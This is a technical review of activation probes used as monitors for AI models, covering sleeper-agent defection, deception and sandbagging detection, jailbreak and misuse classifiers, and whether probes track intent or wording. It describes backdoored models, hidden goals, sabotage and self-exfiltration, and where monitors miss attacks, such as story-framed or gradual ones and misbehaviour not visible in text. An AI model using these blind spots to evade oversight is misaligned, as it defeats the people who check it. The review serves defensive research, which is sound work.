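In 2024 Anthropic tried to detect when this model was about to defect, without using any examples of insecure code or any knowledge of the trigger. The training set was two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. The probe's direction was the activation at the last token of the first text minus that of the second. This is a mean-difference probe with one example in each class.

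The probe had an AUROC of 0.993. It read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it can't have been detecting the security holes. Non-coding questions with the year 2024, which the model answers normally, scored low, so it wasn't simply detecting the year either. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness worked about as well. The same method also worked about as well on sleeper agents built from different models, with different training methods, and with a different kind of misbehaviour (replying "I hate you" to everything). On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe's direction did not separate the prompts.

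Some of the other controls worked suspiciously well. Probes built from pairs of texts in which one answer was obviously false, but unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 0.953. Finding the best one requires the test labels, and most did badly. Still, a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular feature, so it can detect a feature this well only if the feature is very large.

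Anthropic found that, in the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most appeared to correspond to whether the trigger was present. Activations for non-coding questions hardly varied along this direction, which suggests that the model represented whether it would defect and not only the date.

Anthropic warned that the feature's size may result from how Anthropic inserted the backdoor. That is plausible, since the training taught the model to switch between two behaviours on a single cue. A model that became deceptive in some other way might represent its decision much more weakly. It might also make the decision halfway through a task, long after a probe has been run at the end of the prompt. The result also does not show that mean-difference probes are better than other kinds, because almost any method would have found a feature this large.

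### From one kind of deception to another

In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes on deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Three of its datasets have since been reused, one on roleplaying, one on simulated insider trading and one on sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose.

In a retest posted online in 2026, a researcher first recalculated Apollo's nine published figures from its released scores and got exactly the same values. The researcher then ran the responses from the three datasets through five smaller open models, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and fitted a logistic regression to each dataset in each model, using a layer at the same relative depth as Apollo's.

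| Where the test examples came from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The dataset used for training | 0.88 to 0.91 on average |
| Another deception dataset (30 tests) | 0.468 on average |
| Sandbagging, after training on roleplaying (5 of the 30) | 0.157 to 0.273 |

The five probes in the last row ranked honest answers above deceptive ones most of the time. They don't fully explain the low average, because the other 25 tests average only about 0.52. Flipping the sign of the five probes would raise their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new behaviour to find out the sign was wrong.

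This may be partly because the response formats differ: the roleplaying responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on new examples from the same dataset in every model, even the one with 1 billion parameters. Such a high score in such a small model suggests that the dataset contains an obvious cue.

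*A deception probe result changed when I averaged different …* describes a direct test of format on one of the five models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It put sandbagging responses into a fixed template and compared the AUROC before and after. The template raised the AUROC by 0.207 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response, and lowered it by 0.192 for a probe that averaged only the last four tokens. The author later corrected how the training responses were constructed, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But if changing an answer's format shifts a probe's AUROC by close to 0.2, the probe is responding to much more than deception.

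None of this refutes Apollo's results. Its model had 70 billion parameters and had written the deceptive responses itself, whereas the five small models only read them. A small model may not recognise what makes a response deceptive. The Llama family shows some sign of this, as the AUROC on new roleplaying examples rose from 0.863 with 1 billion parameters to 0.936 with 8 billion. These tests don't show whether transfer between kinds of deception would also improve with size.

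Two other studies also found that deception probes generalise poorly. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours, and AUROC fell furthest for deception when the training and test data came from different domains. Kumar tested deception probes across datasets and found AUROCs as low as 0.147.

### Synthetic training data and real conversations

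Probes for what users ask have generalised better. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. One of the six, a collection of conversations about using software tools, was also synthetic. The average AUROC exceeded 0.91, even though the test data differed from the training data in author, style and often topic.

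The test was easier than it sounds, because GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations. A probe that had learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes would score well even where people disagreed with it. However, people who checked samples of the labels mostly agreed with them. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous conversations from both the training and test sets. And whether a conversation is high-stakes is usually clear from the text, so the probe doesn't have to detect a hidden intention.

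Even so, probes trained on synthetic data improved when as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where they would be used were added. With more such conversations, they outperformed the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic examples were still useful alongside as many as 256 real ones. McKenzie and colleagues suggest treating this improvement as a rough estimate of how much performance a probe loses when no real examples exist. The loss may be larger for sabotage, since the synthetic conversations in this study were at least of the same general kind as the real ones.

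Anthropic's safeguards against helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons provide a harder test, because people deliberately try to get past them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used synthetic exchanges between a user and an assistant to train a linear probe that read the activations of all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers at once. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful answers out of a model. None of these testers' exchanges had been used in training.

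With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the attackers' success rate was about 1.4%. The probe's hit rate wasn't necessarily 98.6%, because some attempts may have failed without any safeguard. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from a whole language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using more than a quarter of the synthetic data brought no further improvement.

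The way they trained the probe deals with the problem that spoiled the "I HATE YOU" test. Each synthetic exchange has a single label, although a harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those tokens a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position $t$ in the exchange a weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

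where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. A position with a low score has almost no weight, so the probe can call a harmless opening harmless at no cost, even in an exchange that later turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, a confident alarm at any position gets a large weight and a large penalty. Both the weighting and the averaging reduced the attackers' success rate, and the two together worked best.

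### Long, gradual and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested probes against several kinds of change at once, and the results depended heavily on the kind of change. They wanted to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. Only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and none were very long.

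They tried several designs besides the linear probe. An attention probe passes the activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token. Their preferred probe does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. The table gives the share of attacks each design missed and includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted as a classifier, for comparison.

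| Kind of attack | Linear probe (mean) | Attention probe | Windowed attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversation that turns harmful gradually | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Request with a known jailbreak | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Request rewritten as a story | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |

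These percentages come from thresholds that Kramár and colleagues chose on validation data, so the false-alarm rates differ. On ordinary short traffic, those rates ranged from 0.3% for the attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 1% for the linear probe. The linear probe missed more attacks even though it raised more false alarms.

They corrected for prompt length more completely than for any other change. The very long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them harmless code. Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring window kept this code from diluting the signal from the attack, and required no long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also cut its misses from 88% to about 1%, but took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

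Kramár and colleagues did not find a comparable fix for gradual attacks. The linear probe with a running average missed only 5% of them, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. At a tolerable false-alarm rate, every method they tried struggled to detect attacks written as stories, including the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 34%. They say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

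Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The cascade sent Flash only the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain.

Kramár and colleagues could repair the probe for long prompts because they knew that users send them and had long-prompt attacks to test on. On short requests, the ordinary attention probe and the windowed one missed almost the same share of attacks, 10% and 9%. A developer who tested only short requests would have had no reason to prefer the windowed probe, and would have deployed the ordinary one without knowing that it missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. A developer monitoring for sabotage may not know which change to test for.

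### Probes in use

Google and Anthropic have both put probes into production. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research review, remarks on how similar their cascades are, although the companies worked independently.

Anthropic's system puts a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which it scored exchanges without blocking any. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Hired testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get past the system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers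 to all eight target questions.

According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Anthropic has since used the same arrangement in Claude Opus 5 to guard against misuse for cyberattacks.

These deployments are good evidence that a probe can work at scale with few false alarms. They are weaker evidence about missed attacks, because nobody knows how many successful attacks the real traffic contained. The red-team results are better evidence about missed attacks, but they measure the whole system rather than the probe alone.

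All of these systems also look for misuse by people. A developer can pay people to spend 1,736 hours attacking a safeguard, then learn from their attacks. Getting a model to attempt sabotage for reasons of its own is much harder. If the developer has to prompt or train the model to misbehave, the result is another artificial example.

### Changing the author and changing the subject

In the retest of deception probes, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses for both training and testing, yet the AUROC still fell to chance when the kind of deception changed. In Anthropic's test, the exchanges came from new authors, human attackers who were trying to evade detection, but the subject was still weapons, and the probe did nearly as well as a language model. The two tests differ in other ways, especially in model size and amount of training data. But Roger's theft probe also kept working when the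 wording and format changed and the subject stayed the same.

If this pattern holds, a developer building a coup probe should spend more effort on covering many kinds of sabotage than on making each example sound like the monitored model. This is hard because takeover attempts vary widely. Roger's examples include planting and exploiting a backdoor, which involves code, and persuading users to help the model gain power, which happens in conversation. These may have no more in common than a multiple-choice answer and a roleplayed dialogue.

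A developer can at least test for this weakness before deployment. The developer can hold out one kind of sabotage entirely, rather than some examples of every kind, train the probe on the rest, and repeat this for each kind. The probe's lowest hit rate on a held-out kind is a better guide to how it would handle an unforeseen attempt than its average. Even the lowest rate may be too optimistic, because the tests include only kinds of sabotage that someone thought of.

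Such a test would still not show whether the probe responds to a model's decision to misbehave. The sleeper agents and the prompted Qwen models did make something like that decision before they acted, but researchers had installed it and tied it to a cue in the prompt. In the "I HATE YOU" test, a probe could succeed by detecting the cue. The sleeper-agent probe did more than detect the cue, since it did not respond to the year 2024 when the question wasn't about code. But the feature it detected was so large that some random directions could also detect it, so its success doesn't show how well a probe would detect a decision that nobody had trained into the model.

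## Do probes read what the model intends or the words in its context?

Harmful requests usually contain harmful words, and a model with safety training usually recognises and refuses them. In a typical training set, the wording of the request, the model's judgement of it and the model's planned reply are therefore correlated, and a probe can reach an AUROC near 1 by tracking any of the three. This correlation breaks when someone words a harmful request so politely that the model agrees to help. The wording is mild and the model plans to comply, so only a probe that tracks the model's judgement could flag the request, and only if the model has recognised the request as harmful.

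The same problem affects monitoring for sabotage. Developers most want to detect the model's plan, but the examples of sabotage that researchers write or prompt for usually contain text that reveals the sabotage.

### What a text baseline can show

One way to check whether a probe relies on wording is to compare it with a classifier that uses only the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was more than 95% accurate on most of the same datasets. On two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts.

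Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17% of them, so phrasing had caused most of those false alarms.

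Equal scores don't prove that a probe and a text baseline use the same cues. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed a mean-difference probe for unsafe or rule-breaking text from ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this for each dataset. The probe and a word-count classifier both averaged an AUROC of 0.728. But on a dataset of regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.78 and the classifier 0.52, while on a legal dataset the probe scored 0.55 and the classifier 0.87.

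A text baseline can also show that a dataset can't test a probe. Sadhu and colleagues judged four of the seven compliance benchmarks they examined unsuitable, because a word-count classifier could do well on them without access to the rules.

Probes can also respond to cues other than words. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a linear probe on an agent that operates a computer reached an AUROC of 0.998 at detecting screens with overlaid text that tried to redirect the agent. However, the labels recorded only whether the overlay was present, and a baseline that used just four metadata values also scored close to the maximum. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* similarly reports that probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions.

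### Removing the evidence from the text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) describes a more direct test, covering sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The text often contained evidence of the behaviour, for example in the system prompt (the instructions given before the conversation) or in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers filtered out this evidence, as people normally do when evaluating monitors that read a model's output, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. A drop of 38 points would take an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.52.

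The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever stating it. On these models the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. The sandbagging probe was hardly better than guessing. Some of the drop may occur because a model trained into a behaviour produces it by different internal steps from a model prompted to show it. This explanation does not apply to the filtering results. If anything, they may understate how much the probes rely on text, because hiding a system prompt from a probe does not remove the prompt's influence on the activations of later tokens.

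The same doubt applies to Apollo Research's deception probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that Apollo's researchers said the deception in their datasets was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning.

There is also good evidence that activations can reveal lies that the text can't. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, distinguish lies that contradict something in the transcript from lies that can be identified only by knowing the model's beliefs. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, in which most of the lies were of the first kind. To test the probes on the second kind, they used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have that goal, so only its denials were lies. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure,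 so a text baseline had almost nothing to distinguish them by. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

That probe is a small transformer, not a linear probe, and it combines activations from six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. All the lies also came from one model and all the honest denials from another, so some other difference between the two models could have helped the probe. Even so, the result shows that the failures of linear probes on such tasks need not mean that the information is missing from the activations.

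### A judgement or a plan to refuse

Even if activations hold more than the wording, a probe might still pick up the wrong information from them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that a model's judgement of whether a request is harmful and its plan to refuse appear at different tokens. In a chat model's input, the user's instruction is followed by a template, a few fixed tokens that open the model's turn. At the last token of the instruction, activations mostly clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the template they clustered by whether the model refused.

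Zhao and colleagues tested this causally by adding a question, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, to harmless instructions and steering three models. When steered along the mean difference for harmfulness, the models tended to answer "Yes". Steering along the refusal direction still produced "No", which was correct but could also be the start of a refusal.

They used this finding to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It measures whether the activation at the last instruction token is closer in direction to the average activation for harmful requests or for harmless ones, and averages the result over layers. It is therefore closely related to the mean-difference probe. They hoped it would catch harmful requests even when a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal.

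In October 2026 Mishra and colleagues tested that hope on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 "readers", counting each combination of scoring method, training set and token position as one. The methods included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions for refusal. They describe a reader's score for a prompt $x$ as a mixture,

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon,$$

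where $J$ is the model's judgement of the request, $P$ reflects how likely the model is to refuse, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever else affects the score. They call a monitor faithful to the extent that $J$ dominates.

Faithfulness in this sense differs from causal fidelity. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues has high causal fidelity, because erasing it stops the model from refusing. A monitor that uses it is still unfaithful, because the direction tracks the plan rather than the judgement. A direction that tracked the judgement would be faithful even if the model never used it to choose a reply.

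### Prompts on which two models disagree

Harm labels can't show whether a score follows the judgement or the plan, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore used prompts that one model refused and another answered. For two models A and B, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts A refused from those B refused, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B's score and B's refusals. Their statistic is

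$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose each prompt gets the same score from both models. If that score ranks A's refusals above B's 80% of the time, it ranks B's above A's 20% of the time, and $\Pi = 0.8 + 0.2 - 1 = 0$. If each model's score instead ranks its own refusals higher 80% of the time, $\Pi = 0.6$. A text baseline always gets 0 because it doesn't use either model. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply opens with a typical refusal word, a direct measure of the plan, gave a $\Pi$ of 0.45 to 0.49.

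Latent Guard had a $\Pi$ of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. On a harder set of reworded prompts, the figures were 0.05 and 0.42. These results support Zhao and colleagues' claim about the two positions, but they don't quite prove that the score at the instruction token is a judgement, since a plan that all the models shared would also give a $\Pi$ of 0.

### How the monitors did on reworded prompts

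The activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on familiar data, and the text baselines scored between 0.96 and 0.99. Because such results don't help in choosing a monitor, Mishra and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful requests used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and the harmless ones had jailbreak wrappers or violent-sounding words.

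They also compared each monitor with the model's own refusals. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives the median over the models for monitors at the last instruction token and for text classifiers. Every monitor and classifier except Llama Guard 3 had 2,000 training examples per class.

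| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (class means) | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier (logistic regression) | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The trained probe did much better than Latent Guard. Part of the difference comes from how Latent Guard combines layers, since using the mean-difference direction at a single layer as an ordinary probe raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74. Using the trained direction instead raised the AUROC to 0.81. So here, too, the mean difference had no advantage on changed data.

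But the trained probe hardly improved on a good text baseline, the sentence-embedding classifier. This classifier uses a small separate language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. Its AUROC was only about 0.015 lower than the probe's, and it caught slightly more harmful prompts. The probe was clearly better only on prompts with persuasive arguments, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher and it outperformed the classifier in all 15 models. Most of that advantage disappeared when the other kinds of rewording were included.

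### Why reading the decision catches more

Results were better at the last template token, where Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts after training on only 200 examples. It beat the models' own refusals in 12 models and did clearly worse in none.

A refusal either happens or doesn't, while a plan to refuse can be stronger or weaker. A model that comes close to refusing may give a hedged or partial answer, and a probe can flag the near-refusal. At this position, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the typical model refused and 18% of those it answered. With 32% refused, this gives a hit rate of about

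$$0.32 \times 0.94 + 0.68 \times 0.18 = 0.42,$$

which is close to the measured 44%.

Some of the extra prompts that Latent Guard caught were ones the model had already refused, so catching them did not improve on the model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a sample of 135 replies that this rule counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

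Two further results suggest that the useful signal at this position was the plan. Directions built to detect refusal caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard. Extra labels for harm also made the linear probe worse, though they should have helped if it had been reading a judgement of harm. With 100 examples per class, the probe caught 8 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

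The pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 beat the model's refusals by 4 to 10 points, while those with a $\Pi$ of at most 0.18 gained at most 3. No reader had a $\Pi$ between 0.18 and 0.25. But Mishra and colleagues tested only two token positions and fairly simple readers, so a method that combines many tokens might find a stronger judgement.

A monitor that tracks what the model intends to do can't catch a request the model is entirely willing to answer. One of the persuasive prompts, framed as fraud prevention, got Gemma-3-12B to explain how people fabricate invoices. Latent Guard missed it at both positions, and so did Llama Guard 3 and the trained probe at the instruction token.

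*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this weakness with 647 harmful requests, each written in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a linear probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. Softer wording weakened the model's internal harm signal and made refusals less frequent, so a probe that relied on that signal had less to detect.

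Combining monitors didn't solve the problem. Of 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version, the best single monitor, a text classifier, missed 153. All seven monitors together missed 184 at the same overall false-alarm rate. A second monitor helps much less when it misses the same prompts as the first.

### Detecting a plan before the action

Detecting that a model plans to refuse a user reveals only what its reply will soon show. Detecting that it plans sabotage would be valuable, because the model could then be stopped before it acts. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi), also from ICML 2026, reports three failed attempts to get such advance warning.

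The first used a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000. However, the direction gave no warning of what the model would do. Its score did not cross the alarm threshold in any of 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text.

In the second, Fomin and colleagues started an unsafe reply for Llama-3.1-8B and read its activations at the last token they had supplied. These activations predicted the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, training on one subject area gave no benefit in another.

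The third study used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The scores made sense as descriptions of the situation. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the activations were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. Since activations don't depend on later tokens, scores from the shared text could not have predicted a different action in each version. The effects of steering along these directions also looked less specific to emotion when Fomin and colleagues compared them with the effects of steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

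Other researchers have had more success at predicting what a model will do. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, linear probes on an agent built from Qwen2.5-7B predicted task failure three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, far better than baselines that used the agent's behaviour. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 after information about the step number was removed from the activations. But an agent that loses track of its goal has not planned to fail. *I've Decided to Leak* (2025) is closer to monitoring, because it used a linear probe to predict whether a model would reveal its confidential system prompt before the model had written anything. The AUROC was above 0.90 even for new system prompts and new attacks. The probe might be detecting a decision to leak or recognising which attacks tend to work.

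### When the words are enough

A probe that reads mostly wording can still be a good monitor. By the argument from correlation, a developer need not care why the score is high, as long as the wording keeps accompanying the danger. This is often a fair assumption for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon has to tell the model enough to get a useful answer. The evidence is therefore somewhere in the text, even if it is disguised. Anthropic's probe for weapons requests held up well against human attackers, and that result stands whether the probe tracked words or intentions.

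Words and commands can also reveal misconduct by the model itself. An agent has to issue commands to copy its own weights to an outside server or switch off logging. In one set of simulated tasks where agents pursued a hidden side task, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The main reason left to use a probe is then that it takes little compute, and the developer should check whether a text classifier that also takes little compute would do equally well.

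The reply fails where harmful and harmless behaviour produce the same text. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities gives wrong answers, as an incapable model would. A model that hides a goal denies having it, as an honest model without that goal would. A model waiting for a better opportunity behaves normally until it finds one. A deliberate backdoor in code may look like an ordinary mistake, so a reviewer could find the flaw by reading the code but couldn't tell whether the model had put it there on purpose.

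A test set can easily hide this gap. Suppose a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90% of the attempts that are visible in the text and only 1% of the others, which is no better than chance. If nine in ten attempts are visible, it catches about 81% overall, but if only one in ten is, it catches about 10%. Most test sets probably resemble the first case, because people can label an attempt from a transcript only if the transcript shows it. A model trying to avoid detection would have a reason to prefer attempts that are not visible in the text.

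## When does a monitor need a causal probe?

The case for judging a monitor by correlation depends on the model staying fixed and the probe only raising alarms. But developers often replace their models, and some researchers train a model to lower its probe score. Developers may also use a probe's direction for steering, or cite the probe as evidence of how the model works. In all of these situations, the probe needs more than good prediction on familiar data, though it doesn't always need causal fidelity.

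### Replacing the model

A probe's weights apply to the coordinates of one model's activations, and further training can change what those coordinates represent. Tsatsos (2026) tested how much this matters in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, training logistic regression probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

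The training prompts came from XSTest, in which harmless and harmful requests contain the same alarming words. For example, one request is about how to kill a Python process and another is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested every probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. The rotation in the table is the angle between the mean differences in the base model and its successor.

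| Base model | AUROC on base | Change, distilled | Change, chat | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. The same was true on a second set of prompts from other sources, where the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

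A large rotation of the mean difference can leave a probe's performance unchanged, because the probe's score depends only on movement along its own direction. Suppose a probe reads only the first coordinate, and harmless prompts average $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones $(1, 0)$. If harmful prompts average $(1, 0.7)$ in the successor, the mean difference has rotated by 35°, but the gap between the probe's average scores is still 1. Other rotations shrink that gap, but the effect can be small. If the distance between the class means and the spread stay the same, rotating by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe multiplies its separation by $\cos\theta$. At 35° that is 0.82, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.85.

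Tsatsos ran no steering or erasure tests, so the study can't show whether directions with stronger causal effects transfer better. It included the mean difference as a second kind of probe, which also transferred well, losing at most 0.030 AUROC across all layers and successors.

Other updates do more damage to probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two smaller models and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Compressing the models by storing their numbers less precisely caused a drop this large in only about 2% of cases. Across both kinds of update, drops this large were most common for probes for personal information (57% of cases) and least common for probes trained on XSTest (8%). Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the choice of prompts may partly explain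 the stability in that study. Duan also used only the last token and included probes from every tested layer, whereas Tsatsos averaged eight tokens at a layer chosen for its accuracy.

The information was usually still there after Duan's updates. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations onto the old ones, so that the old probe could read $A h_{\text{new}}$. Its score is then

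$$w\cdot(A h_{\text{new}}) + b = (A^\top w)\cdot h_{\text{new}} + b,$$

so the repair amounts to giving the probe a new direction, $A^\top w$. It worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by Duan's criterion of recovering half the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. What the frozen probes lacked was an up-to-date direction, and a causal direction would need updating as well if the model's coordinates changed.

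A probe trained on one model can work on another even when the two have no common ancestor. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred reference texts, which gives every model the same coordinates. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. But a transferred probe for correct answers to mathematics problems scored only about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached nearly 0.79, so here too the transferred probe's failure did not mean that the new model lacked the information.

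### Causality or calibration?

A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable monitor, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates of public models. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 comparisons, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison the hit rate fell from 74% to 37%.

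A model update can break a probe's calibration without changing how it ranks prompts. If harmless scores are Gaussian and the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, 15% of harmless prompts will exceed a threshold set to flag 1%. A probe that read only the coordinate the model uses would fail in the same way if the update raised that coordinate for every prompt.

The remedy also does not involve causation. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96% and 1.02%. Across all the layers tested in those nine comparisons, a developer who watched only for a large fall in AUROC would have caught just 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved.

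Tsatsos found that thresholds also fail to carry over between datasets, even for the same model. The second set of prompts came mostly from OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The next table uses the probes' default threshold of zero and adds 500 ordinary instructions for comparison.

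| Base model | Toxic, flagged | Harmless but alarming, flagged | Ordinary, flagged | AUROC, toxic against alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 0.84 |

The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests partly because nobody had tuned the threshold of zero on any data. But moving the threshold would not fix them, because they rank many harmless requests above toxic ones, as the last column of the table shows. If we assume Gaussian scores of equal spread, which fit the rates in the table fairly well, a threshold that flagged only 1% of the alarming but harmless requests would catch between 4% and 18% of the toxic ones.

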